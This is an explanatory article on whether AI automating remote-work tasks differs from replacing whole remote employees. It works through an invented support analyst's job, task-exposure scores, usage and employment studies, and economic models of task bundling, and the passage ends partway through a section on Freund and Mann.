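# Automating remote tasks versus replacing whole remote employees

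## What is the difference between automating tasks and replacing an employee?

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. AI systems already do some of this work, such as drafting emails, writing code, translating documents and answering customers' questions. Economists, employers and AI researchers often argue about whether, or when, AI will "automate remote work". The phrase can mean either that AI does the individual tasks that remote employees now do, or that it takes an employee's place.

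A task is a separable piece of work with its own output, such as drafting a reply to a customer. A job is the whole set of duties, relationships and responsibilities that one employee holds in one organisation. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, such as translator. Jobs and occupations are easy to confuse because government statistics describe occupations, while employers fill jobs. Two customer-service representatives belong to the same occupation even if they sell different products, answer to different managers and follow different refund rules.

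An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without instruction at each step. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent can read a complaint, look up the account, correct the bill and write to the customer.

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could take over a remote employee's job with no more adjustment by the employer than a new hire needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase in 2024 in the *From GPT-4 to AGI* section of *Situational Awareness*. He described an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues, uses the company's software and works alone on a large project for the equivalent of weeks. He compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and doesn't yet know the company's documents, code or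 people.

A drop-in worker can need some training and still meet the standard set by a new hire. O*NET OnLine, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the usual on-the-job training for a customer service representative as anything from a few days to a year. An employer might therefore spend weeks explaining things to a drop-in worker, but would not have to rebuild the team's procedures around it.

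With these terms in place, the two meanings become two milestones:

- The task milestone: AI can do each task that remote workers do.
- The job milestone: AI can hold a remote worker's job.

The word "each" covers rare and awkward tasks as well as common ones, so a high average score across tasks would not be enough. It also allows different AI systems to do different tasks. "Hold" implies keeping the job for months, inside one organisation, with responsibility for all of it. The job milestone refers to "a" job, so AI could reach it in one occupation long before others. A forecast about all remote jobs is a much stronger claim.

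### A support analyst's week

Suppose a company sells invoicing software to small businesses and employs six remote customer-support analysts. One of them works 40 hours a week, and her job description lists ten tasks.

| Work | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Answer routine questions by chat and email | 9 |
| Investigate complaints and find their cause | 5 |
| Correct bills and issue refunds up to a set limit | 3 |
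| Record each contact in the customer database | 3 |
| Refer unresolved cases to engineering or billing, with a summary | 3 |
| Telephone customers who are angry or about to leave | 3 |
| Check that promised corrections were made | 2 |
| Update the public help articles | 2 |
| Compile the weekly report on complaints | 2 |
| Recommend changes to the product or to billing procedures | 1 |
| **All listed tasks** | **33** |
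| **Duties that nobody listed** | **7** |

The company and the hours are invented. The tasks loosely follow the thirteen that O*NET OnLine lists for customer service representatives, an occupation that had about 2.8 million employees in the United States in 2024.

The unlisted seven hours include asking an engineer which of two similar faults a customer has, following up with a colleague in billing who hasn't replied, and showing a new analyst the problems with the refund screen. Other parts of the job take almost no time, such as remembering that one large client pays on a different date because someone agreed to it by telephone two years ago and never wrote it down. Her manager also comes to her when a refund goes wrong.

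O*NET OnLine has a similar split. It leaves coordinating other people's work, training others and building teams out of its thirteen tasks and lists them separately as general "work activities". Yet 57% of the workers surveyed called working with a group or team extremely important in their job, and 37% said the same of coordinating or leading others. A short task list is therefore a poor guide to what matters in the job. This matters when researchers use such lists to score an occupation's exposure (the extent to which AI could speed up or perform its tasks).

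To meet the task milestone in this job, AI must produce the ten listed outputs to the analyst's standard. In an investigation, for example, it receives the complaint, the account records and access to a test account, and it returns the cause. Somebody else chooses the complaint, gathers the records and decides what to do with the answer. This help can matter a good deal. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a commentary on two conflicting measurements of AI's ability to do remote work, points out that what AI can do in theory with a well-specified task differs from what it can do in a real workplace.

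To reach the job milestone, the AI has to start with a login, the job description and the name of a manager. It has to work out which of forty open complaints is urgent and whom to ask about it. It has to learn about the client with the odd payment date before sending that client a late-payment notice, and still remember the date six months later. It has to do the seven unlisted hours of work as well as the other 33. The company also has to decide who is responsible for a wrong refund, since the analyst no longer is.

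An AI might reach the job milestone without being able to do every task in the job, because employers keep people who are bad at parts of their jobs. An AI that handled angry callers poorly might still hold the analyst's job if it cleared the email queue and her colleagues took the calls. An AI could also pass a separate test on each of the ten tasks and still fail in the job because it kept forgetting what it had learned about clients.

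The analysts could also lose their jobs if AI reaches only the task milestone. Automating the listed tasks leaves each of the six with seven hours of work, or 42 hours in total, which is roughly one full-time job. If the company can combine those hours into a single post, five analysts lose their jobs even though no AI system has taken over a whole job. Whether it can do so depends on how closely the remaining duties are tied to the automated tasks. For example, an analyst may notice that five complaints have a common cause only because she read all five, so she would miss it if she no longer read complaints.

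The 42 hours may also change. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), warns against treating a job as a list of tasks that AI removes one by one. Once some tasks are automated, the remaining ones may expand, new ones may appear, and firms may redesign the job by combining the remaining tasks or dividing them among specialists. The support company might turn two analysts into account managers who call clients before problems arise, or have one check the AI's refunds full-time. Subtracting the automated hours from the old job description would not predict either change.

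### Ability, cost and permission

Both milestones concern what AI can do. Whether the analyst still has her job next year also depends on what AI is cheap enough to do and what her employer lets it do. People often confuse the three when they argue about automation.

Cost is the easiest to put in figures. US customer service representatives earned a median of $21.53 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine. At that wage, the analyst's listed tasks cost about $710 a week and her whole job about $861. An AI that does the listed tasks must cost less than $710 a week to save the company money on wages. If a colleague on the same pay spends ten hours a week checking its replies, the limit drops to about $495. The true limits are somewhat higher, since employers pay for more than wages. The saving is real only if the company cuts the freed hours or finds a good use for them. So an AI system that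 matches the analyst on every task could still be a bad purchase, and a worse but very cheap one might be worth buying for routine questions, where a mistake does little harm.

Whether AI is allowed to do a task is a separate question. The company might let AI draft refunds but let only a person issue them. A client's contract might forbid the company from sharing the client's records with an outside AI provider. In some professions, the law would also affect what AI may do. Even Aschenbrenner, who expected very rapid progress, acknowledged that regulation or society's choices could slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

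Evidence on one of these points can therefore mislead about the others. If a company has not replaced its analysts, the AI may be unable to do their work, too expensive once the cost of checking its work is included, or capable and affordable but not authorised. A successful laboratory test does not show whether the AI would be affordable or authorised.

### How much work is remote?

The usual starting point is an estimate from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, in Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). They classed an occupation as impossible to do at home if O*NET's surveys of US workers showed, for instance, that people in it worked outdoors every day or that operating vehicles or equipment was very important to it. They classed every other occupation as possible. By this rule, people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and those jobs paid 46% of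 all wages.

Dingel and Neiman call this share an upper bound, because they ignored many job features that make working from home difficult but not impossible. Under their survey rule, 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers could work from home, and moving teachers out of that group would lower the total by about six percentage points. When they instead judged each occupation by hand, they got 32%. The two methods differ more for office and administrative support, which includes customer service representatives, with 65% by the survey rule and 51% by hand. The shares also vary between countries, from under 25% in Mexico and Turkey to over 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

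Nearly five years later, Epoch AI counted tasks instead of jobs. Its analyst had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in the O*NET database as remote or not, and checked a small random selection by hand. By this count, people could do about 34% of tasks remotely. This does not confirm the earlier figure of 37%, which was a share of jobs. Only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote, and only 18% had their top three. Many remote tasks therefore belong to occupations that also need someone on site. The estimate of how much work is remote depends on whether one counts tasks or jobs, regardless of what AI can do.

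Epoch AI suggests that its figure differs from Dingel and Neiman's because theirs reflects the standards of 2020, when people accepted remote versions of services they would ordinarily want in person. The figures probably also differ partly because Dingel and Neiman weighted each occupation by the number of people in it, whereas Epoch AI's 13% is a share of occupations, so a very large occupation may count no more than a tiny one.

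Actual telework falls well short of the 2020 estimate. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 22.4% of people at work in 2025 teleworked for at least some of their hours, and 10.5%, or about 16.6 million people, did so for all of them. In office and administrative support, the figures were 25.1% and 14.0%. The overall rate was almost unchanged in March 2026, according to the bureau's *22.6 percent of workers teleworked in March 2026* (2026). Among workers aged 25 and over, telework made up 16.7% of all hours worked, according to bureau data available in June 2026.

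Technology explains only part of the shortfall. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) classified nearly 600 million job advertisements from five English-speaking countries by whether they offered at least one remote day a week. In the occupations that Dingel and Neiman classed as suitable for home working, an average of 16% of US advertisements in 2025 offered this, but the share ranged from almost nothing to 59% depending on the occupation. Advertisements understate remote work, since some employers don't discuss it until the interview. But Hansen and colleagues also found large differences between employers in the same industry hiring for the same occupations, and they conclude that remote work depends on how firms choose to design jobs as well as on what the work allows.

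For questions about AI, estimates of how much work could be done remotely are more useful than counts of people who work remotely now, because software can reach a job done on an office computer as easily as the same job done at home. In the United States, people could do roughly a third of the work remotely, while about one worker in ten is fully remote now.

### Why the difference matters for forecasts

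Forecasts of when AI will automate remote work depend on what the forecaster counts as automation. One forecaster may mean an AI system that can produce any piece of remote work on request. Another may mean a system that a manager could hire in place of a support analyst and leave alone until the next review. These two could agree on every fact about AI's progress and still name different years. They could also name the same year but expect different outcomes, the first expecting better tools for six analysts and the second expecting no analysts on the payroll. A third forecaster may mean the year in which companies actually let the analysts go, which also depends on cost and permission. Readers need to know which event each date refers to before comparing the dates.

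## What do task-exposure scores measure?

Most estimates of how much work AI could affect start from a list of tasks. Raters judge whether AI could help with each task, and researchers average the judgements to get an exposure score for each occupation. These scores are evidence about the task milestone, but they use a lower standard, because a task counts as exposed if AI would make it much faster, even if a person still does part of it.

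The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which examined how widely large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might affect work in the United States. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

### How a task gets its label

The scored tasks came from an edition of the O*NET database that had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, each tied to one occupation. The database also had 2,087 "detailed work activities", which different occupations can share. These activities can be very imprecise. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

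For each task or activity, the rater imagined a worker of average skill with access to OpenAI's most powerful model. The rater then judged whether the model would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. There were three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model can't halve the time, or can do so only by making the work worse. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction also get E0.
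- E1, direct exposure: the model can halve the time on its own, through an ordinary chat window.
- E2, exposure through software: the model can't halve the time on its own, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

The imagined model was weak by current standards. It could take in only 2,000 words of context and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied the facts. Summarising a long report therefore needed extra software, which made it E2. *GPTs are GPTs* calls the threshold of one half somewhat arbitrary, and sets it high because real time savings were expected to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

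They then combined the labels into three scores, each a share of the occupation's tasks:

- α (alpha) = E1
- β (beta) = E1 + half of E2
- ζ (zeta) = E1 + E2

Alpha is the lower bound and zeta the upper bound. Beta, the paper's default measure, gives E2 tasks half weight because the software requires further investment. In most of the paper's calculations, tasks that the database marks as "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. The paper mostly ignores finer differences in importance and acknowledges that this produced some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

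The human raters were the authors, who labelled the plainly physical activities, and contractors experienced in reviewing GPT models' output for OpenAI. The contractors knew the models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they often judged work they had never done. Separately, an early version of GPT-4 labelled every task.

The human and GPT-4 ratings matched on alpha 81% of the time, but they would have matched about 75% of the time by chance, since each put about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22 for alpha, against 0.65 for zeta, so they agreed fairly well on whether an LLM could help at all but poorly on whether a chat window was enough. Even on zeta, the human raters' labels made 15 occupations fully exposed, while GPT-4's made 86.

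### The support analyst's scores

The table applies the 2023 rubric to the ten listed tasks of the invented support analyst. Another rater could reasonably disagree with several of the labels.

| Task | Hours a week | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions by chat and email | 9 | E2 | The rubric gives software that suggests live replies as an example of E2 |
| Investigate complaints | 5 | E2 | Requires a search of account records |
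| Correct bills and issue refunds | 3 | E2 | Requires a link to the billing system |
| Record each contact | 3 | E1 | Mostly summarising a short conversation |
| Refer unresolved cases, with a summary | 3 | E1 | Mostly summarising |
| Telephone angry or departing customers | 3 | E0 | Depends on human interaction |
| Check that promised corrections were made | 2 | E2 | Requires access to account records |
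| Update help articles | 2 | E1 | Editing text |
| Compile the weekly report | 2 | E2 | A week's complaints exceed 2,000 words |
| Recommend changes | 1 | E0 | Most of the time goes on deciding what to recommend |

Three tasks are E1, five are E2 and two are E0. If every task has equal weight, the scores are:

- α = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%
- β = (3 + 2.5) ÷ 10 = 55%
- ζ = (3 + 5) ÷ 10 = 80%

Weighting the tasks by hours gives 24%, 56% and 88%. These results are sensitive to single labels. If a rater labeled routine questions E1 because a chatbot can draft a reply to a pasted question, that change alone would raise the hour-weighted alpha from 24% to 52%.

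The analyst's exposed tasks take 29 hours of her 40-hour week. If AI halves that time, her week shrinks to 25.5 hours. If AI does those tasks entirely, it shrinks to 11. Her zeta would be 80% in both cases, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 80% of her job. A team of six such analysts would still need about four people in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

### The headline figures

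Using beta and the human labels, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the choice of score. The share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed was only 3% with alpha but 49% with zeta. *GPTs are GPTs*, the version that *Science* published in 2024, gives equivalent figures of 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

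The same spread appears in the count of tasks. LLMs alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks, and added software would raise that share to 47% according to the human raters and 56% according to GPT-4. Most of the estimated exposure therefore came from software that the raters thought someone could build. Developers have since built much of it, and current models can take in far more than 2,000 words. The figures are best read as what people familiar with LLMs expected in 2023.

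Earlier researchers had scored occupations in other ways. In 2017, Frey and Osborne had experts judge whether a sample of occupations could be automated, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. Webb compared the wording of patents with the wording of job tasks. Felten and colleagues linked advances in AI to the human abilities that each occupation requires. With the other measures held constant, Frey and Osborne's scores had a slight negative correlation with the human raters' LLM scores. Eloundou and colleagues attribute this to physical work, which isn't exposed to LLMs. Their human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest alpha of any occupation, 76.5%, and found no exposed tasks for dishwashers.

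Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when the software would arrive or when firms would adopt it, and their definition of exposure does not separate helping workers from displacing them. They say a high score doesn't necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. They also concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks misrepresents how people do most of their work.

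### What a score leaves out

An exposure label doesn't record how often the AI fails. If the AI calculates 95% of refunds correctly but gives no sign of which 5% are wrong, the analyst must check every refund, which could use up the time saved. A rater who pictured a typical refund would still have marked the task as exposed.

The scores also treat tasks as independent. The analyst's weekly report depends on her records of each contact, so an AI that records the wrong cause of complaints will make the report, and any recommendation based on it, unreliable. Economists have modeled such links between tasks, and in some of these models workers keep their jobs even when most of their work is automated.

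The calculation leaves out unlisted work. The analyst's hour-weighted beta is 56% across her 33 listed hours. If her seven unlisted hours count as unexposed, it falls to 46% across the full 40-hour week.

The scores account for cost only through beta's half weight for E2, which is the same whether the software costs a thousand dollars or a million. They don't account for whether software is allowed to do the task. Prescribing allergy medication, for example, is labeled E2 in the rubric, with a note that a person still has to make the final decision. In *AI and jobs*, a review of exposure measures, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that the prevailing measures assess whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens.

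### Measuring actual use

Newer measures are meant to capture some of these factors by looking at what people already do with AI, since few people will use a tool that is too unreliable, expensive or restricted. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, built one such measure, observed exposure, for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They began with Eloundou and colleagues' scores and counted a task as covered only if an LLM could in theory speed it up and Claude's records contained enough work-related use for that task. Fully automated use got full weight, and use that helped a person do the task got half. They then averaged across the tasks in each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

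Suppose the records show that, for the support analyst's tasks, companies are automating replies to routine questions and workers are getting help with the three writing tasks labelled E1. The nine hours of replies count in full and the eight hours of writing count at half, which makes 13 of the 33 listed hours, or 39%, compared with her hour-weighted beta of 56%.

The gap is larger in the real data. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94%, while Anthropic found that Claude covered 33% of tasks. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers had no observed exposure. The gap may come partly from the models' limits and partly from legal constraints, missing software or the need for people to check results. For example, the 2023 raters marked authorising drug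 refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic's measure also misses work people do with other companies' models.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects lower employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for occupations with higher observed exposure, by about 0.6 percentage points for every ten percentage points of exposure. Anthropic found no such relationship with the 2023 scores alone. This is modest support for the observed exposure measure, since the bureau's projections could be wrong.

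Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for their occupation, selected the ones they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. The different sets of exposure scores they tested explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in this use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks.

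Workers used AI less in clerical and administrative work than predicted exposure would suggest, perhaps because of their technical skills or rules on compliance and privacy. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, and in most tasks fewer than half of the workers used AI. A task's exposure score can't explain why only some of the workers who do that task use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues also doubt measures built from chat records. The software that sorts chats into tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it overuses generic categories. For example, a lawyer polishing a brief would look like an editor. In OpenAI's data, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task listed only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the correlation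 between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

The survey is incomplete too, because it asks workers about their own AI use and would miss a system that answers customers automatically without any employee using AI. Anthropic can see this traffic and reports a growing amount of it in customer service. This may be one reason customer service ranks so high in Anthropic's measure while clerical work looks less affected in the survey. Neither source shows whether the AI did the work well.

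Part of the problem is that some tasks in the database are vague. For the occupation closest to AI research, one task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything a programmer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a much more detailed list of over sixty tasks at leading AI companies, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work. At 4, it completes most of the task under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Exposure scores can give all three cases the same label. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and a list of what people do now may not fit AI systems that organise research differently.

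### What happens to employment in exposed jobs?

Researchers also use exposure scores to group workers and compare what happens to them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less-exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. An occupation's score is the same for new and experienced workers, so exposure alone can't explain the difference between them.

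Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined an exposure measure from OpenAI with data on adoption. Since the introduction of LLMs, the rates at which workers find and switch jobs have fallen more for those with high exposure and adoption than for others. These workers have also changed what they do within their existing jobs noticeably more than others have.

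An average score also hides how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested whether that spread matters, using data from 2010 to 2023. They searched online résumés for ways employees had applied AI at their firms, used a language model to extract each application, and compared its wording with that of tasks in O*NET. For example, a JPMorgan employee's work on forecasting risk and fraud matched a credit analyst's task of reporting on the risk of a loan. Because firms apply AI to different tasks, the same occupation could be highly exposed at one employer and barely exposed at another.

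For each occupation in each firm, they calculated the average exposure of its tasks and how far the exposure was concentrated in a few of them. In the paper's first version, Hampole and colleagues measured the spread as a variance. If task *j* has exposure *e*ⱼ and importance *w*ⱼ, and the importance weights add up to one, then:

- average exposure: m = Σ wⱼeⱼ
- spread: V = Σ wⱼ(eⱼ − m)²

Suppose two jobs each have ten equally important tasks. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.3. In the second, three tasks have an exposure of 1 and the other seven have an exposure of 0. The average is 0.3 in both jobs, but the variance is 0 in the first and 0.21 in the second.

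Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive, so comparing them directly with other firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in where firms had historically recruited. If a firm's usual universities began to produce more AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for that firm. The researchers assume that this increase in graduates was unrelated to the firm's need for other staff. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An equal rise in how concentrated the exposure was in a few tasks increased the share by about 7.5%, because workers could move their effort to tasks that AI had not taken over.

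Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed, but firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which slightly more than made up for the loss. The data largely predate generative AI, so these magnitudes may not hold for current systems. The study also infers substitution from the similarity of two texts, without observing AI do the task. Job advertisements provide some support for this inference, because firms asked for the related skills less often after applying AI to a task.

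In their model, software that files expense reports frees workers for other tasks, while even a basic customer service chatbot can reduce demand for workers because it affects most of what they do. A tool that compiled only the support analyst's weekly report would give her two more hours for complaints, but a chatbot that handled part of nearly every task would leave her far fewer tasks on which to spend the time it saved.

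## Why can most of a job's tasks be automated while the worker stays?

The employer's gain from automating the support analyst's weekly report depends on how that task relates to her other tasks, and economists disagree about how to model that relationship.

In an additive model, each task contributes a fixed amount to output, regardless of what happens to the others. If AI takes over the tasks that fill 90% of a team's hours, one person in this model can produce what ten did. Exposure scores share this assumption. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, considers it almost certainly wrong for most jobs.

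Even in an additive model, nine people in a team of ten lose their jobs only if customers buy no more than before. Suppose the price falls to a tenth of what it was, in line with the labour needed. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales grow by a factor of 10^ε, and each worker produces ten times as much, so the team now needs 10^ε people. That is about three people if ε is 0.5, ten if it is 1 and 32 if it is 1.5.

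Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%, which could expand to fill the day. Gans points out that there might instead be less work for lawyers, for example, and firms might need fewer of them. Amodei's suggestion is more plausible if the last 10% becomes more valuable once AI does the rest, which can happen when tasks depend on each other.

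### When task qualities multiply

The standard model of such dependence is Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, contributions to a product are multiplied rather than added, so one bad contribution lowers the value of all the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to the tasks within one worker's job.

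A simplified version has three tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. The worker has three hours, and the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it. Her best plan is to spend one hour on each, which gives an output of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The firm can instead give any task to a machine that does it at a fixed quality *q*. The worker then divides her three hours among the remaining tasks.

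| Tasks done by machine | Her hours on each remaining task | Output | Best choice when *q* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | below 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.5 | *q* × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25*q* | 0.44 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | *q* × *q* × 3 = 3*q*² | 0.75 to 3 |
| 3 | none | *q*³ | above 3 |

The limits in the last column come from comparing neighbouring rows. One machine is better than none when 2.25*q* is greater than 1, which means *q* must be above 0.44. A second machine is worth adding when 3*q*² is greater than 2.25*q*, which means *q* must be above 0.75. A third is worth adding only when *q*³ is greater than 3*q*², which means *q* must be above 3.

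The firm can therefore gain from automating one task with a machine less than half as good as the worker, because she then has more time to do the other two well. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It also explains why she keeps the last task for so long, since she can spend all three hours on it. At *q* = 2, the machine does every task twice as well as she originally did, but output is 12 if she keeps the last task and 8 if the machine does all three. In a ten-task job with ten hours, a machine would need a quality of 10 to replace her on the last task.

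That last task is a bottleneck, meaning that its quality or speed limits the value of all the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other like this. Some models of how AI automation affects economic growth also include bottlenecks. In *GATE* (2025), the tasks that AI can't do limit total output, but they limit it less as workers move into them.

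### What changes when the firm counts wages?

The limits of 0.44, 0.75 and 3 leave out the worker's wage and the rent on the machines. Suppose first that the firm has one such position and sells every unit of output at the same price. Once *q* exceeds 0.75, keeping her on the last task adds 3*q*² − *q*³ units. The firm keeps her if those units are worth more than her wage minus the rent on a third machine.

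Her contribution rises to 4 units at *q* = 2, then falls to 0.84 at *q* = 2.9 and zero at *q* = 3. Better machines therefore make her more valuable at first but eventually unnecessary. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, but Gans warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible.

The result changes much more if the firm can run as many copies of the machines as it likes. Suppose each machine costs a tenth of the worker's wage and *q* is 1, so the machines are only as good as she was at the start. She and two machines produce 3 units for 1.2 times her wage, or 0.40 of her wage per unit. Three machines without her produce 1 unit for 0.3 times her wage, or 0.30 per unit. The firm can therefore produce the same 3 units with three sets of machines for 0.9 times her wage, a quarter less than with her.

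At these prices, the firm starts using one machine when *q* reaches about 0.49. At about 0.78 it goes straight from one machine to three, so the worker loses her job without first being reduced to a single task. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly.

Running more copies of an AI helps only if quantity can make up for quality. It can for routine replies to customers, where a company needs many adequate answers, but not for legal strategy, where a client needs one good plan and has no use for three mediocre ones. The O-ring argument therefore gives more reason to expect workers to keep their jobs in work like legal strategy.

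The cost of setting up the automation matters too. Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still needs her. If the automated task is the only one left, the firm can stop paying her, so it has a much stronger reason to spend the money. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are higher.

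### What keeps tasks together in one job?

In the O-ring example, the remaining tasks stay with the worker who always did them. A firm might instead separate them from the automated tasks and employ fewer people to do only those that remain. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this choice for a job with two tasks. AI can help the worker with one task inside the existing job, or do that task by itself while a person does the other. A job's bundle of tasks is weak if little is lost by separating them and strong if a lot is lost.

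Suppose each customer contact takes a support analyst 12 minutes, 9 of them routine and 3 delicate. If AI helps her with the routine part, it takes 6 minutes, so she needs 9 in total. If AI does the routine part alone, she needs only the 3 delicate minutes plus a handover, in which she finds out what has already happened. Splitting the work this way saves her more time than AI help does if the handover takes less than 6 minutes. With a one-minute handover, each contact takes her 4 minutes instead of 12, and two analysts can handle what six did before. With a ten-minute handover, the company does better to have her handle the whole contact with AI's help.

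A weak-bundle job can therefore shrink even though AI can't do all of it. In the example, the six analysts keep their jobs only if the number of contacts triples. Garicano and colleagues conclude more generally that the usual substitution of machines for workers occurs in weak bundles when demand responds little enough to price. In strong bundles, AI improves the worker's performance and she keeps a larger share of the revenue.

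In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why splitting a job can be costly:

- **Unpredictable demand.** A routine call about a bug may reveal a much harder problem with the account, so the company can't tell in advance which calls to send to AI.
- **Spillovers.** Doing one task can make a worker better at another. An analyst who has talked to the customer, for example, may find the fault sooner.
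- **Measurement.** When AI drafts and a person signs, it can be hard to tell who caused an error, and clients and regulators want someone to be liable.

Wu spent time at a Chinese customer-service company that had used a specialised model for two years. The company still relied on people to notice what customers left unsaid and to avoid exchanges that could end up on social media. A senior manager there thought that separating these tasks from the routine work would require too much switching between AI and staff. This is direct testimony about the difficulty of splitting up a job, but it comes from one firm and one generation of software.

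Garicano's examples from whole occupations are harder to interpret. He describes booking travel as a weak bundle, and employment of US travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this to the remaining agents moving to more expensive services, though the average would also rise if the lowest-paid agents left.

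He calls accounting a strong bundle and bookkeeping a weak one, and cites official projections that by 2034 employment will grow 5% for accountants and fall 6% for bookkeeping and related clerks. But he applies these labels already knowing the outcomes or projections. Unless someone measures the cost of unbundling separately, "strong" may mean little more than that people are still employed in the job.

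### Which workers gain from the tasks that remain?

A job can survive automation while the people in it earn less. According to *Expertise*, by Autor and Thompson, the effect on wages and employment depends on whether machines take over an occupation's expert tasks, which require specialised knowledge or training, or its inexpert ones. Automating the inexpert tasks makes the remaining work harder, so fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. Automating the expert tasks allows more people to do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall.

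Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled work, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
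|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pattern also held across 303 US occupations. Autor and Thompson matched task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared. They measured expertise by the rarity and specialisation of the words in each description. This avoids judging the tasks by hand but could overrate the skill in tasks described with jargon. Separately from the effect of expertise, they found that occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them.

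Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because computers made clerks so productive that employers needed fewer of them, whatever skills the job required. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. A weak bundle could also produce fewer, better-paid clerks, so we can't tell from these figures alone which explanation is right.

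AI can also affect workers in the same occupation differently. Two lawyers might each divide their time equally between documents and clients. The first has a skill of 10 with documents and 4 with clients, and the second has the reverse. They are equally productive until AI takes over the documents. Both then spend all day with clients, and the second is two and a half times as productive as the first.

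In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) put this idea into a model of the US labour market. They grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 categories and estimated workers' skills from their wages and choice of occupation in a long-running survey. A single category took up more than half of the working time in only 2% of occupations. They then simulated automating the tasks most exposed to large language models.

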